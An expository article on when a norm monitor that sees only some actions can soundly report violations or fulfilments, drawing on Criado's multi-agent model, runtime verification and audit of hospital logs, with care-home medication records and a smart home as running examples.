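# Sound detection of norm violations when a monitor sees only some actions

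## Norms, monitors and what a monitor sees

Norm monitoring means watching what agents do and checking it against rules about what they must and must not do. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. Most of the formal work comes from multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies groups of agents who each make their own decisions. In this literature, a monitor is the system that observes the agents and gives each rule a verdict of violated, fulfilled or unknown. Real monitors miss a good deal, although researchers have often assumed that they can observe everything. It therefore matters which verdicts a monitor can justify from what it does observe.

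A care worker has to give a resident one tablet between eight and nine in the morning. At noon the manager finds that the box for that tablet on the medicines chart is blank. Did the resident miss her dose?

In *Experiences of operational managers regarding record keeping by new professional nurses*, a study in South African public hospitals, one manager repeats a nurses' saying, "if you did not write it, you did not do it". The saying may be sound advice on keeping records, but it is false as a description of what happens on wards. De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010), in *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!*, watched nurses care for 21 surgical patients in an Italian hospital and then read the nursing records. The records included only 40% of the activities they had seen. The match between care and record was 47% for technical procedures and 3% for teaching patients about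 their care.

A study of drug rounds comes closer to the manager's problem. For *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system*, observers compared what nurses did with what they entered for 557 doses on a new electronic chart. They found four blank boxes. The patient had received the dose in two of these cases but not in the other two. Four boxes are far too few to give a rate, but they show that a box can be left blank whether or not the patient received the dose.

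So the manager cannot tell from the empty box whether the resident went without her tablet, but the box is good evidence that a worker failed to sign the chart. Signing is a separate duty from giving the tablet. CQC, the care regulator in England, expects care workers to sign medicines records and enter the correct date and time. Signing is a controlled action, which means that every execution of it passes through a point the monitor watches. Nobody can sign the chart without leaving a signature on it. Giving a tablet is not a controlled action, because a worker can do it without touching the chart.

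### The four parts of a norm

To reason about such cases in general one needs an exact notion of a rule. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, uses a definition that was already common in the field. A norm has four parts:

⟨deon, target, activ, expir⟩

The part *deon* is O for an obligation or F for a prohibition ("forbidden"). The *target* is the action that the norm obliges or forbids. The activation condition, *activ*, and the expiry condition, *expir*, are sets of facts. A norm comes into force, or becomes relevant, when the state of the world satisfies its activation condition, and it remains relevant until a state satisfies its expiry condition. If one state satisfies both conditions, the norm is not relevant in that state. The care worker's duty is an obligation whose target is giving the tablet, and it activates at eight o'clock and expires at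 nine.

Whether agents comply then depends on what they do while the norm is relevant:

| Norm | An agent performs the target before the norm expires | The norm expires and nobody has performed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | fulfilled | violated |
| Prohibition | violated | fulfilled |

Under this definition, agents may by default do or not do anything that no norm mentions. Norms apply to all agents alike, so a monitor needs to establish only that an act took place, not who did it. If a second care worker gives the tablet at half past eight, that fulfils the obligation. Criado notes that the definition could easily include the responsible agent. Norms also govern actions rather than conditions of the world. A rule against opening a window is different from a rule against the window being open, and the difference has practical effects.

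### Actions done and actions seen

Criado defines an action by its precondition, the set of facts that must hold for an agent to be able to perform it, and its postcondition, the set of facts that hold afterwards. Opening a window has the precondition that the window is shut and the postcondition that it is open, so anyone who sees a person open a window learns that it was shut before and is open now.

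For simplicity, the model assumes that an action always has the same effects and that the world changes only when agents act. Wind cannot blow a window open, for example. Each agent performs at most one action at a time. Several agents may act at once if their actions do not contradict one another, so one person cannot open a window while another closes it.

The history is the full sequence of actions that agents executed, but a monitor observes only part of it. Act is the set of actions that agents execute at a given step, and Obs is the set of those actions that the monitor observes. In an earlier paper, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), Criado and Jose Such illustrate the difference with three robots that move between offices and must not enter an occupied one. One robot travels along a monitored corridor, while the other two enter an occupied office through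 unmonitored corridors, so Act contains three moves but Obs contains only the first robot's. A monitor that relies only on what it observed detects no violation, and neither offender is sanctioned.

Observation is incomplete when an action in Act is missing from Obs, and inaccurate when Obs contains something that did not happen or misrecords something that did. Hospital records show both faults. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compares what was said in 135 filmed bedside encounters on surgical ward rounds with the written notes. Of 1,230 points that mattered for the patient's progress, the doctors taking notes left out 348 (28.3%) and recorded 50 (4.1%) incorrectly. In one case, the team said that a patient's stomach tube had drained 100 millilitres, but the doctor wrote 600.

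Inaccurate entries can be deliberate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. One described entering the same body position at a set hour for every patient in rooms 9 to 16. On the drug rounds, too, false entries outnumbered missing ones. With the electronic chart, nurses had signed for 14 doses that patients never received and had failed to sign for two that patients did receive.

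Records also arrive late. Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026), in *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, spent almost 120 hours observing two wards of a Belgian hospital. Nurses had entered only 23.32% of the recorded interventions without a delay, so a box that is empty at noon may be signed by evening. A harder problem for a monitor is that 20.34% of the observed types of intervention never appeared in the record, so the monitor cannot tell from the record whether a nurse performed them.

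Criado assumes that observation may be incomplete but is accurate. In symbols, Obs ⊆ Act, so everything the monitor observes did happen, and other things may have happened as well. This assumption describes a working sensor on a window reasonably well, but it poorly describes a chart that busy people fill in by hand. Conclusions that rest on it need further argument before they can be applied to such a chart.

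### Two ways to read a gap

The nurses' saying and the manager's doubt correspond to two conventions in database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977, published 1978) asked how a program should answer questions from recorded facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove the statement from the record. Under the open-world assumption, it treats a statement as false only if the record proves it false, and as unknown if the record proves it neither true nor false.

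Reiter's example of a sensible closed-world reading is an airline's database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them. In a smaller example, a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. Its records list a as teaching A and B, b as teaching B, and c as teaching C. A program asked who does not teach B would answer c and d under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption it could not name anyone, because the records do not rule out that c or d teaches B.

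To get the names under the open-world assumption, the school would have to record the negative facts too. This example has eight negative facts (a does not teach C, b does not teach A, and so on) and four positive ones, and in most real databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive. Leaving them out saves a great deal of work, but Reiter noted that this convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not treat a blank as "no".

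The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Reiter considers a database that records only that a property holds of a or of b. In the care home, suppose the resident remembers that either Anna or Ben gave her the tablet but cannot say which. The manager cannot prove that Anna gave it, so the assumption implies that she did not. The same reasoning implies that Ben did not. These conclusions contradict the manager's knowledge that one of them did.

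Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the two ways of interpreting a database equally reasonable. That is true as a matter of logic, but which one suits a particular record depends on how entries get into it. An airline has to enter a flight to run it, whereas a care worker can give a tablet and forget to record it on the chart.

Criado's model applies the closed-world assumption to states of the world and the open-world assumption to the monitor's knowledge. A state of the world is a list of the facts that hold, and any fact missing from the list is false. The monitor's knowledge is a partial state, which may contain "the window is open", "the window is not open", or neither. If it contains neither, the monitor does not know whether the window is open. Everything in a partial state should be true of the world, but the partial state may leave out much that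 is true.

### Preventing violations or answering them

A designer can avoid this difficulty by making violations impossible, which researchers call regimenting a norm. For example, a lock could keep the window shut whenever the air conditioner is running. Criado objects that people find it frustrating when they cannot open their own window. Regimenting can also be unsafe, since no designer foresees every situation in which breaking the rule would be right, such as opening the window to let out smoke when a pan catches fire.

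If people remain free to act, nobody can predict what they will do or prove in advance that they will comply. That rules out the usual methods for verifying a system before use, such as testing or model checking (a systematic search through everything the system could do). The alternative is enforcement, where the designer lets violations happen, detects and sanctions them, and rewards compliance.

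Criado's case against locks is strongest where a single violation does little harm. A sanction comes only after the act, so most people would lock a cupboard of morphine rather than rely on punishing thieves later. Where a designer does choose enforcement, much more depends on the monitor, because a sanction requires a verdict, while a lock works even if nobody learns what happened. Criado assumes that the monitor applies the sanction once it has detected a violation, so a mistaken verdict punishes someone who did nothing wrong. The top priority in designing such a monitor is therefore soundness, the property of never reporting a violation or fulfilment that did not happen.

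### A smart home with two devices

Criado develops the theory using a small example, a home with one window, one air conditioner and a thermostat. The household can perform eight actions. Two devices for sale, r1 and r2, each observe some of these actions.

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition | Device that observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | window shut | window open | r2 |
| close | window open | window shut | r2 |
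| turnOn | air conditioner off | air conditioner on | r1 |
| turnOff | air conditioner on | air conditioner off | r1 |
| increase | air conditioner on, temperature not lowered | temperature raised | r1 |
| decrease | air conditioner on, temperature not raised | temperature lowered | r1 |
| increaseToBaseline | air conditioner on, temperature lowered | temperature no longer lowered | r1 |
| decreaseToBaseline | air conditioner on, temperature raised | temperature no longer raised | r1 |

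At the start the window is shut, the air conditioner is off and the thermostat stands at its baseline, which somebody has already set to the best temperature. The monitor knows all of this. Three prohibitions apply:

- n1 = ⟨F, increase, always, never⟩ forbids raising the temperature.
- n2 = ⟨F, decrease, always, never⟩ forbids lowering it.
- n3 = ⟨F, open, air conditioner on, air conditioner off⟩ forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on.

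Here "always" stands for a condition that every state satisfies, and "never" for one that no state satisfies. Since n1 and n2 never expire, the household can violate them but can never reach a point where it has fulfilled them. Both norms allow people to return the thermostat to its baseline, because that is a different action from the one each norm forbids. The wording of n3 leaves a larger gap. Someone who opens the window and then turns on the air conditioner wastes as much electricity as someone who does so in the reverse order, but breaks no norm, because nobody performed *open* while n3 was relevant.

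Each device also senses the facts that go with its actions. Device r1 costs 5 and senses whether the air conditioner is on and whether the temperature is above or below the baseline. Device r2 costs 1 and senses whether the window is open. The owner has a budget of 5, which is not enough for both. The choice looks easy for n1 and n2, since everything about them happens at the thermostat. But n3 forbids opening the window, which only r2 can observe, and whether n3 is relevant at that moment depends on the air conditioner, which only r1 can sense.

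## Sound verdicts and the difference between obligations and prohibitions

Any device the owner buys will miss some of what the household does, so the monitor must determine which verdicts it can still give.

Besides soundness, researchers judge monitors by completeness. A complete monitor reports every violation and fulfilment that happened. Basin et al. (2014) split large logs among several computers and apply both standards to violations. The computers should report only actual violations, and at least one of them should report each violation. If ten residents of a care home miss a dose, a monitor that names seven of them and nobody else is sound but incomplete in its reports of violations, while one that names all ten plus a resident who took her tablet is complete but unsound.

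It also matters what people take a monitor's silence to mean. In the robot example from *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, the monitor misses two robots entering an occupied office and detects no violation. Its silence is not a false report if it means "unknown", but a building manager who takes it to mean that every robot complied is wrong. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) call this error a silent false all-clear. They consider it worse than a missed detection because readers cannot tell it from a true all-clear. Their definition of soundness also rules out false alarms, so a monitor cannot stay sound by raising an alarm at every gap in its observations.

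### Checking every possible history

To determine what it may report, a monitor lists every history compatible with its observations and the known rules of the world, such as the rule that nobody can open a window that is already open. It reports "violated" if agents violate a norm in every such history, "fulfilled" if they fulfil it in every such history, and "unknown" otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, expresses the same idea in terms of knowledge by saying that an observer knows something is true if it is true in every execution that would have looked the same to that observer.

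The test is sound because the true history is always on the list. No sound monitor can report more. Suppose the list contains one history in which an agent violated the norm and another in which the agents fulfilled it. The monitor receives the same observations in both, so whether it answers "violated" or "fulfilled", its answer would be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random would not help, because a sound monitor must never give a false verdict and a random choice sometimes would.

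Kekatos and colleagues apply the same argument to monitors that must answer by a deadline. In their setting, several robots send reports to a central verifier, and an adversary can delay or block the reports but cannot forge them. If proof of a violation needs events from at least two robots, no monitor can be sound, answer by every deadline and never answer "unknown". When each robot does its part of the violation and the adversary blocks one robot's report, the verifier receives the same messages as it would if that robot had done nothing, so at the deadline it has to guess. The problem disappears if all the evidence arises in one place, if messages always arrive within a known time, or if the verifier can wait indefinitely.

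A monitor that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Kekatos and colleagues exclude it by adding a requirement they call liveness, which says that the monitor must give the correct verdict within a limited time whenever no event is missing. The all-histories test goes further because it gives every verdict that soundness permits, even when events are missing.

All this depends on the rules being true. A false rule can remove the true history from the list, and then the monitor may report something that did not happen. Leaving out a true rule does less damage, because the list gets longer and the monitor answers "unknown" more often, but it still reports nothing false. If a designer doubts a rule, it is safer to leave it out. The same caution applies to monitors that rely on a model of the whole system. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) reviews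 earlier monitors that use such a model as an assumption about unobserved or future behaviour.

### Three steps, one of them unseen

At each of three time steps, a single agent does *a*, does *b* or stays idle. One norm obliges the agent to do *a* by the end of step 3, and another forbids it to do *b*. Both norms are relevant throughout and expire after step 3. The monitor sees steps 1 and 3 but not step 2. It knows of no rule that limits what the agent can do at step 2, so any pair of observations leaves three possible histories.

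| Seen at step 1 | Unseen at step 2 | Seen at step 3 | Obligation to do *a* | Prohibition of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | idle | violated | fulfilled |
| idle | *a* | idle | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| idle | *b* | idle | violated | violated |
| *a* | idle | idle | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| *a* | *a* | idle | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| *a* | *b* | idle | fulfilled | violated |
| *b* | idle | idle | violated | violated |
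| *b* | *a* | idle | fulfilled | violated |
| *b* | *b* | idle | violated | violated |

If the monitor sees the agent idle at both steps, it must answer "unknown" for both norms because each norm's status differs among the three histories. If it sees *a* at step 1, the agent has fulfilled the obligation in all three histories, so the monitor can report this. The prohibition remains unknown because the agent may have done *b* at step 2. If the monitor sees *b* at step 1, it can report that the agent violated the prohibition, but the obligation remains unknown because the agent may have done *a* at step 2.

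The monitor could make nine different pairs of observations in all, and none of them would let it report that the agent violated the obligation or fulfilled the prohibition. Of the 27 possible histories, 19 contain an *a*, and the monitor reports the fulfilment in 15 of these. In the other 8 the agent violates the obligation, and the monitor never reports it. For the prohibition, the monitor reports 15 of the 19 violations and none of the 8 fulfilments. (These are counts of possibilities, not probabilities, since some histories may be much likelier than others.)

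Listing every possible history soon becomes impractical, since twenty unseen steps would allow about 3.5 billion of them. But these norms depend only on whether a history contains an *a* and whether it contains a *b*, so the monitor can just keep track of which combinations are still possible. After an idle step 1, the only possibility is that the agent has done neither. After the unseen step 2, it may have done neither, only *a* or only *b*. An idle step 3 changes nothing. A second unseen step would add the possibility that it has done both, making all four combinations possible. Bollig proves that a designer can always build a finite monitor of this kind if the system model is a finite machine and the property belongs to a standard family of logical formulas about time.

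A rule about how the world works can shorten the list. Suppose that the agent can do *b* only immediately after doing *a*. If it was idle at step 1, it cannot have done *b* at step 2. The monitor that saw it idle at steps 1 and 3 can now report that the agent fulfilled the prohibition, even though it still cannot see step 2. It still cannot determine whether the agent fulfilled the obligation.

### Why one sighting is enough for some verdicts

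To report that the agent fulfilled an obligation to do *a*, the monitor has to show that the agent did *a* at least once while the norm was relevant, so one sighting is enough. To report a violation, it has to show that the agent never did *a* during that time, and a single unseen moment is enough to leave that in doubt. The requirements are reversed for a prohibition on *a*, where one sighting proves a violation and the monitor has to show that the agent never did *a* to report fulfilment.

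Criado builds this difference into four rules:

| Verdict | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Obligation fulfilled | It knows that the norm is relevant and observes the target |
| Prohibition violated | It knows that the norm is relevant and observes the target |
| Obligation violated | It knows that the norm has just expired, it did not observe the target while the norm was relevant, and the target is a controlled action |
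| Prohibition fulfilled | It knows that the norm has just expired, it did not observe the target while the norm was relevant, and the target is a controlled action |

In every other case the monitor returns "unknown". Under the condition about controlled actions, a missing record shows that the action did not happen, because nobody can perform such an action without the monitor recording it.

Without that condition, occasional sightings can prove that someone broke a prohibition or met an obligation, but never that someone obeyed a prohibition or failed to meet an obligation. A manager who passes the resident's room at half past eight and sees a care worker give her the tablet knows that the worker did her duty, but a manager who passes ten times and sees nothing knows very little. A system that relies on sightings alone can therefore punish people for doing forbidden things and reward them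 for doing their duties, but it cannot punish neglect of duties or reward people for avoiding what is forbidden.

Even a monitor that sees 99 steps out of 100 cannot confirm by observation alone that anyone refrained from a forbidden act, because the act could have occurred in the one step it missed.

Kekatos and colleagues remark that the evidence a verifier receives can prove a violation and that compliance is harder to prove. This is true of prohibitions, but for obligations the evidence can prove compliance, and violations are harder to prove. In one of their own examples, robots have to observe every sector of an area. A late report could refute the claim that nobody observed a given sector. Before the verifier may report this violation, it must therefore know which robots belong to the group, and every robot must have committed to a final count of the events it recorded up to a stated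 time.

Counts like these take little bandwidth to send. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, each robot numbers its events and regularly sends a short summary containing the highest number so far. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing report, and a missing summary reveals that the verifier has lost contact with the robot. They tested the system on a surveillance swarm of four robots, in runs that contained nine incidents. Monitors on the individual robots gave nine false all-clears, because each robot kept to the rules while the group broke them. A central monitor that could not return "unknown" gave three, and the new system gave none.

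In a further trial, the researchers left out the summaries, which saved 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per period, but the monitor gave false all-clears at 25 of 72 checks. With the summaries, it gave no false all-clears at 69 checks, although it answered "unknown" at 26 of them. The errors occurred because a monitor that receives no summary cannot tell an idle robot from one whose reports were blocked, and this would also be true in other systems. The error rates may not carry over, because the swarm was small and the researchers simulated the timing of messages.

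### Norms that never expire

The asymmetry arises even for a monitor that sees every action, if the norm never expires. The household can violate the smart home's norm n1 but can never fulfil it, because somebody might still raise the temperature later.

An obligation without a deadline has the opposite problem. If the owner must have the air conditioner serviced, with no date given, she can fulfil the obligation but never violate it, because she can always do it later. Anyone who wants to sanction people for neglecting a duty must therefore set a deadline. The deadline makes a violation possible, but it does not help the monitor see whether one happened.

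### Norms over several actions

In an appendix, Criado extends the rules to norms whose target is a set of actions. An obligation then requires agents to perform every action in the set, while a prohibition forbids them only to perform the whole set, so they may still perform some of the actions.

Suppose care workers must give a resident her tablet and turn her in bed before nine. The monitor has to see both actions to report that they fulfilled this obligation, but it can report a violation once it establishes that one of them did not happen. Adding actions to an obligation therefore makes fulfilment harder to prove and violation easier.

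Criado's rule for reporting such a violation is stricter than necessary because it requires every action in the set to be controlled. Suppose that turning the resident is controlled, because the bed records every turn, but giving the tablet is not. If the bed recorded no turn, the workers violated the obligation in every compatible history, whether or not anyone gave the tablet. The monitor could report this violation under the all-histories test, but under Criado's rule it returns "unknown". The rule is still sound, but it makes the monitor miss some violations that it could safely report.

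Criado also says that norms over alternatives reduce to norms over single actions, and gives a prohibition as the example. Forbidding people to do *a* or *b* is the same as forbidding *a* and forbidding *b*. The reduction does not work for obligations. If a care worker must phone or write to the family, splitting the norm in two would require her to do both. The monitor therefore has to treat this obligation as a whole. Seeing either action proves that she fulfilled it, and she violated it only if she did neither.

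A norm can also target a fact instead of an action. A prohibition on the window being open while the air conditioner is on would cover people who open the window before turning on the air conditioner, whom n3 misses. The asymmetry remains, because one reading of an open window while the air conditioner is running proves a violation, but the monitor can report fulfilment only if a sensor covers the window throughout.

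### How runtime verification came to have three verdicts

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal specifications. Its researchers needed an "unknown" verdict for a different reason. They often write specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for stating that something always holds, or holds at some time, in a run that never ends. An endless run either satisfies such a formula or does not, but a monitor has seen only a finite beginning of the run, which may not be enough to decide.

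Bollig credits Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart with the three-valued solution to this problem. Their monitor checks every possible continuation of what it has seen. It outputs "true" if all of them satisfy the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" if only some do. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) calls this approach "anticipatory" because the monitor gives its verdict as soon as no continuation could change it.

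The results match what happens with norms that never expire:

| Formula | Can a finite record prove it true? | Can a finite record prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* always holds | no | yes |
| *p* holds at some time | yes | no |
| *p* holds at the next step | yes | yes |
| *p* holds again and again for ever | no | no |

A prohibition without an end behaves like "always", and an obligation without a deadline behaves like "at some time". A deadline has the same effect as "at the next step", in that a monitor that sees every action can detect both compliance and violation. Even that monitor can never reach a verdict on formulas like the one in the last row, because *p* may or may not hold again, whatever has happened so far. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, proposes giving up definite verdicts for such formulas. His monitor makes predictions with a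 confidence score, and he guarantees that they will be correct from some point on. Until then they may be wrong, so they are not sound verdicts in the sense used here.

A model of the system can let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) defines the verdict over only the continuations that the model allows. Bollig gives the example of a system that runs normally until it emits either an error or a different signal, and then runs normally for ever. At first the monitor cannot tell whether an error will occur. Once it sees the other signal, it can report that no error will ever occur. Without the model, no finite record could prove this.

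Definite verdicts of this kind are permanent, because they hold in every remaining possibility and further observations can only rule possibilities out. This is also true for a monitor with gaps in its record, as long as what it does observe is accurate.

### Auditing an incomplete log

A monitor that returns "unknown" may still have settled most of the question. In runtime verification, formula progression keeps this partial result by rewriting the specification after each event to include only what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) proved the technique sound and complete up to finite traces in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, and checked the proofs by computer.

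Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) do something similar for incomplete records in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. They wanted to check hospital logs against HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. Such a log can leave a question open because the relevant event is still in the future, part of the record is on another computer, or the law calls for human judgement. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital send a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, but a computer cannot work out what the hospital believed.

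The auditing algorithm *reduce* treats a log as an assignment of "true", "false" or "unknown" to each elementary statement. Given a log and a policy, it checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns the part that is still undecided. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on that part.

One of their example policies allows a hospital to send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Suppose the log shows a message about a patient, sent to her doctor and labelled "surgery", and the consent records for that year are missing. Since the log identifies the recipient as her doctor, the remaining condition is "surgery is a form of treatment, or the patient had consented". A person can immediately confirm that surgery is a form of treatment, so nobody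 has to look for the consent form.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the remainder, and that the remainder contains only statements whose truth the log does not determine. If the remainder is just "true" or "false", the auditor has a verdict that no later entry can overturn.

These guarantees do not ensure that the auditor gets a verdict whenever one is possible. For example, the remainder "the patient consented or she did not" would satisfy all three guarantees, although it is true in every possible history. To catch such cases, the auditor has to consider whole histories, as the general test does, rather than only marking each statement separately.

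The algorithm also leaves many statements for people to judge. Garg and colleagues estimate that, of HIPAA's 84 clauses about sending information, a computer could settle every elementary statement in 17 and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the other 43, people would need to judge more than 20% of the statements.

### An open future and an unseen past

*Reduce* treats all unknown statements the same way, regardless of why they are unknown. An auditor has to distinguish between them, because waiting may settle a question about the future but will not fill a gap in the record of the past.

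As Bollig explains, classical runtime verification assumes that the monitor observes everything, so its third verdict, "?", means only that future events could still decide the run either way. This verdict does not protect against missing observations. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) includes cases in which a standard three-valued monitor gives a definite but wrong verdict because some facts were invisible to it. The monitor made the closed-world assumption, treating any fact missing from its record as false. The paper's alternative monitor records "known to be true" and "known to be false" separately and returns "unknown" in those cases.

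The agent with three time steps illustrates both kinds of "unknown". Suppose the monitor sees it idle at step 1. The obligation to do *a* is undecided because two steps remain, and a monitor that sees every action would give the same answer. Suppose the monitor then misses step 2 and sees the agent idle again at step 3. The answer is still "unknown" because the agent may have done *a* at step 2, but a monitor that sees every action would now have a verdict.

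Between steps 2 and 3, either cause could explain the lack of a verdict, and the monitor cannot tell which. If the agent did *a* at step 2, it has already fulfilled the obligation, and only the monitor's limited view prevents a verdict. If it did not, the obligation is still open. Seeing *a* at step 3 would settle the obligation in either case, but seeing the agent idle would not.

Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some further observation could still lead to a definite verdict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) extends this idea to monitors whose observations are noisy. Missing observations can make a property unmonitorable even when it would be easy to check if the monitor saw every action. Bollig describes a system in which an error may occur once, unseen, and everything looks the same before and after it, so the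 monitor's verdict stays "unknown" forever.

The care home's manager is in much the same position at noon. The tablet was due by nine, so nothing the staff do in the afternoon can change whether they met the deadline. A worker may still sign the chart late, or someone may count the tablets left in the packet, but either would only give the manager evidence about the morning.

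## Control over execution: when an unseen action was not done

The manager would have been spared this doubt if the home had kept the tablets only in a locked dispenser that logged every release. If the log showed no release since the day before, and nobody was holding a tablet from earlier, the manager would know at nine o'clock that no worker had given the resident her dose. The missing entry would prove this without anyone having watched the workers.

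Criado's monitor depends on arrangements of this kind. In the model, a device combines sensors, which read facts such as whether the window is open, with controls, which manage how people carry out certain actions and so let the monitor observe them. If S is the set of devices that the owner has installed, control(S) is the set of actions that those devices control. At each step the monitor observes

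Obs = Act ∩ control(S)

This assumption is stronger than Obs ⊆ Act, which allows an action missing from Obs to have happened or not. If an agent executes an action x in control(S), then x is in both Act and control(S), so it is also in Obs. Therefore, if x is in control(S) but not in Obs, nobody executed it. An action outside control(S) never appears in Obs, so its absence doesn't show whether anyone executed it.

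### From "not seen" to "not done"

The monitor keeps two entries for each norm n. The entry αₙ means that the norm is relevant, and βₙ means that the monitor has observed the target while the norm was relevant. When the monitor learns that a norm has just become relevant, it enters ¬βₙ ("not observed"). It changes this to βₙ if it observes the target and otherwise copies the entry forward. In this notation, the four verdict rules from the previous section are:

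| Verdict | Relevance of the norm | Evidence about the target | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation fulfilled | αₙ now | target ∈ Obs | none |
| Prohibition violated | αₙ now | target ∈ Obs | none |
| Obligation violated | αₙ one step ago, ¬αₙ now | ¬βₙ one step ago | target ∈ control(S) |
| Prohibition fulfilled | αₙ one step ago, ¬αₙ now | ¬βₙ one step ago | target ∈ control(S) |

The extra check is necessary because ¬βₙ describes what the monitor observed, not what the agents did. For example, a version of the smart home's norm n1 might forbid raising the temperature during the day and expire every evening. If the owner has installed only the window device r2, the monitor never observes anyone using the thermostat, so it records "not observed" every evening. Without the check, the monitor would report that the household had fulfilled the prohibition even if someone raised the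 temperature every day.

The two rules that rely on an observed action don't need this check, because every action in Obs is already in control(S). In Criado's model, a monitor records an action either every time or never, unlike the manager, who sees an action only when happening to pass the resident's room.

This check can prevent the monitor from reaching a verdict. For example, the smart home's norm n3 forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on. With r1 alone, the monitor observes someone turning the air conditioner on and later off, so it can determine that n3 became relevant and then expired. It has no record of anyone opening the window, but r1 does not control that action, so the verdict is "unknown". If the owner had also bought r2, the monitor could have concluded from the same lack of a record that the household had fulfilled the norm.

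### Crossing out a history

In the example with three time steps, the monitor saw the agent idle at steps 1 and 3 and missed step 2. Suppose we add a device that records every execution of *a*, including any at step 2, and it records none.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Still possible? | Obligation to do *a* | Prohibition of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | idle | yes | violated | fulfilled |
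| idle | *a* | idle | no | | |
| idle | *b* | idle | yes | violated | violated |

The agent violated the obligation in both remaining histories, so the monitor can report that violation. It cannot yet determine whether the agent violated the prohibition, because the agent may have done *b* at step 2. The monitor has established only that the agent did not do *a* at that step, but the obligation depends on nothing else.

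The monitor can now give the right verdict on the obligation in all 27 possible histories, including the 8 violations it could never report before.

The device also helps a little with the prohibition. Since the agent does only one thing at a time, a record of *a* at step 2 shows that it did not do *b* then. The all-histories test therefore lets the monitor report 4 of the 8 fulfilments. Criado's rules return "unknown" in these cases because *b* is not a controlled action. Neither method can detect the 4 violations in which the agent does *b* only at step 2.

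### Recording an action, blocking it and being able to do it

To conclude from a missing record that an action was not done, a monitor needs every execution of that action to leave a record. The word "control" can be misleading here, because in ordinary English it means being able to stop an action or decide whether to do it, and the monitor needs neither ability.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) distinguishes recording from blocking. It analyses mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism must be able to stop the program, which Schneider calls target control, and must receive correct and complete information about what the program does. Security engineers often meet the second requirement through "complete mediation", in which every relevant operation must pass through the mechanism. Criado's condition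 corresponds to the requirement for complete information and does not involve the power to stop anything.

A mechanism can have that power and still keep an incomplete record. One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To save time, he suggests that the mechanism need not receive steps that would leave its own state unchanged. Sending a message before the program has read a file is such a step, so the mechanism can still enforce the policy without receiving those messages. But if another norm requires the program to send a daily report, the lack of an entry in the mechanism's log is no evidence that the program failed to send it.

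The opposite case is an event that a mechanism always sees but can never stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, give the example of a clock tick. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent by stopping the system, and only-observable ones, which it can merely see. They then compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for a set number of ticks. A mechanism can enforce this by blocking logins until it has counted enough ticks, even though it cannot prevent the failure.
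- After a request, the system must deliver within three ticks. A mechanism cannot enforce this. When three ticks have passed without a delivery there is no violation yet, and the mechanism cannot hold back the fourth tick.

A monitor that records every delivery and every tick can still soundly report a violation of the delivery deadline at the fourth tick, because a delivery would have left a record. Schneider makes a similar point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone waits for a resource. A mechanism cannot enforce this rule, because stopping a computer does not stop time. It could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it can stop the program from taking more steps.

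Terms from the two fields do not match. In the setting that Basin and colleagues describe, the mechanism intercepts every action, so both their "controllable" and their "only observable" actions would count as controlled actions in Criado's sense. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | The monitor can block it | The monitor cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| Every execution leaves a record | a login | a clock tick |
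| Some executions leave no record | a message sent before the program reads a file, under Schneider's shortcut | giving a tablet by hand |

Mechanisms that intervene can also make a log harder to interpret. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that suppress a program's actions or insert new ones without stopping the program. If such a monitor suppresses a message and logs the attempt, the entry does not show that the program sent anything. Anyone who checks that log for norm violations has to know which entries record attempts and which record actions that took place.

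"Control" can also mean what the agent was able to do. A care worker who has the tablets and a free hour can give the dose, but this does not show whether she gave it. Likewise, a monitor may know that an action's precondition holds without knowing what the agent did next.

Inability to perform an action is more informative than ability, because it shows that the action was not done. Nobody can raise the temperature while the air conditioner is off, so if it stayed off all morning, nobody raised the temperature then. A monitor can conclude this without any record of the thermostat, because it follows from a rule about how air conditioners work.

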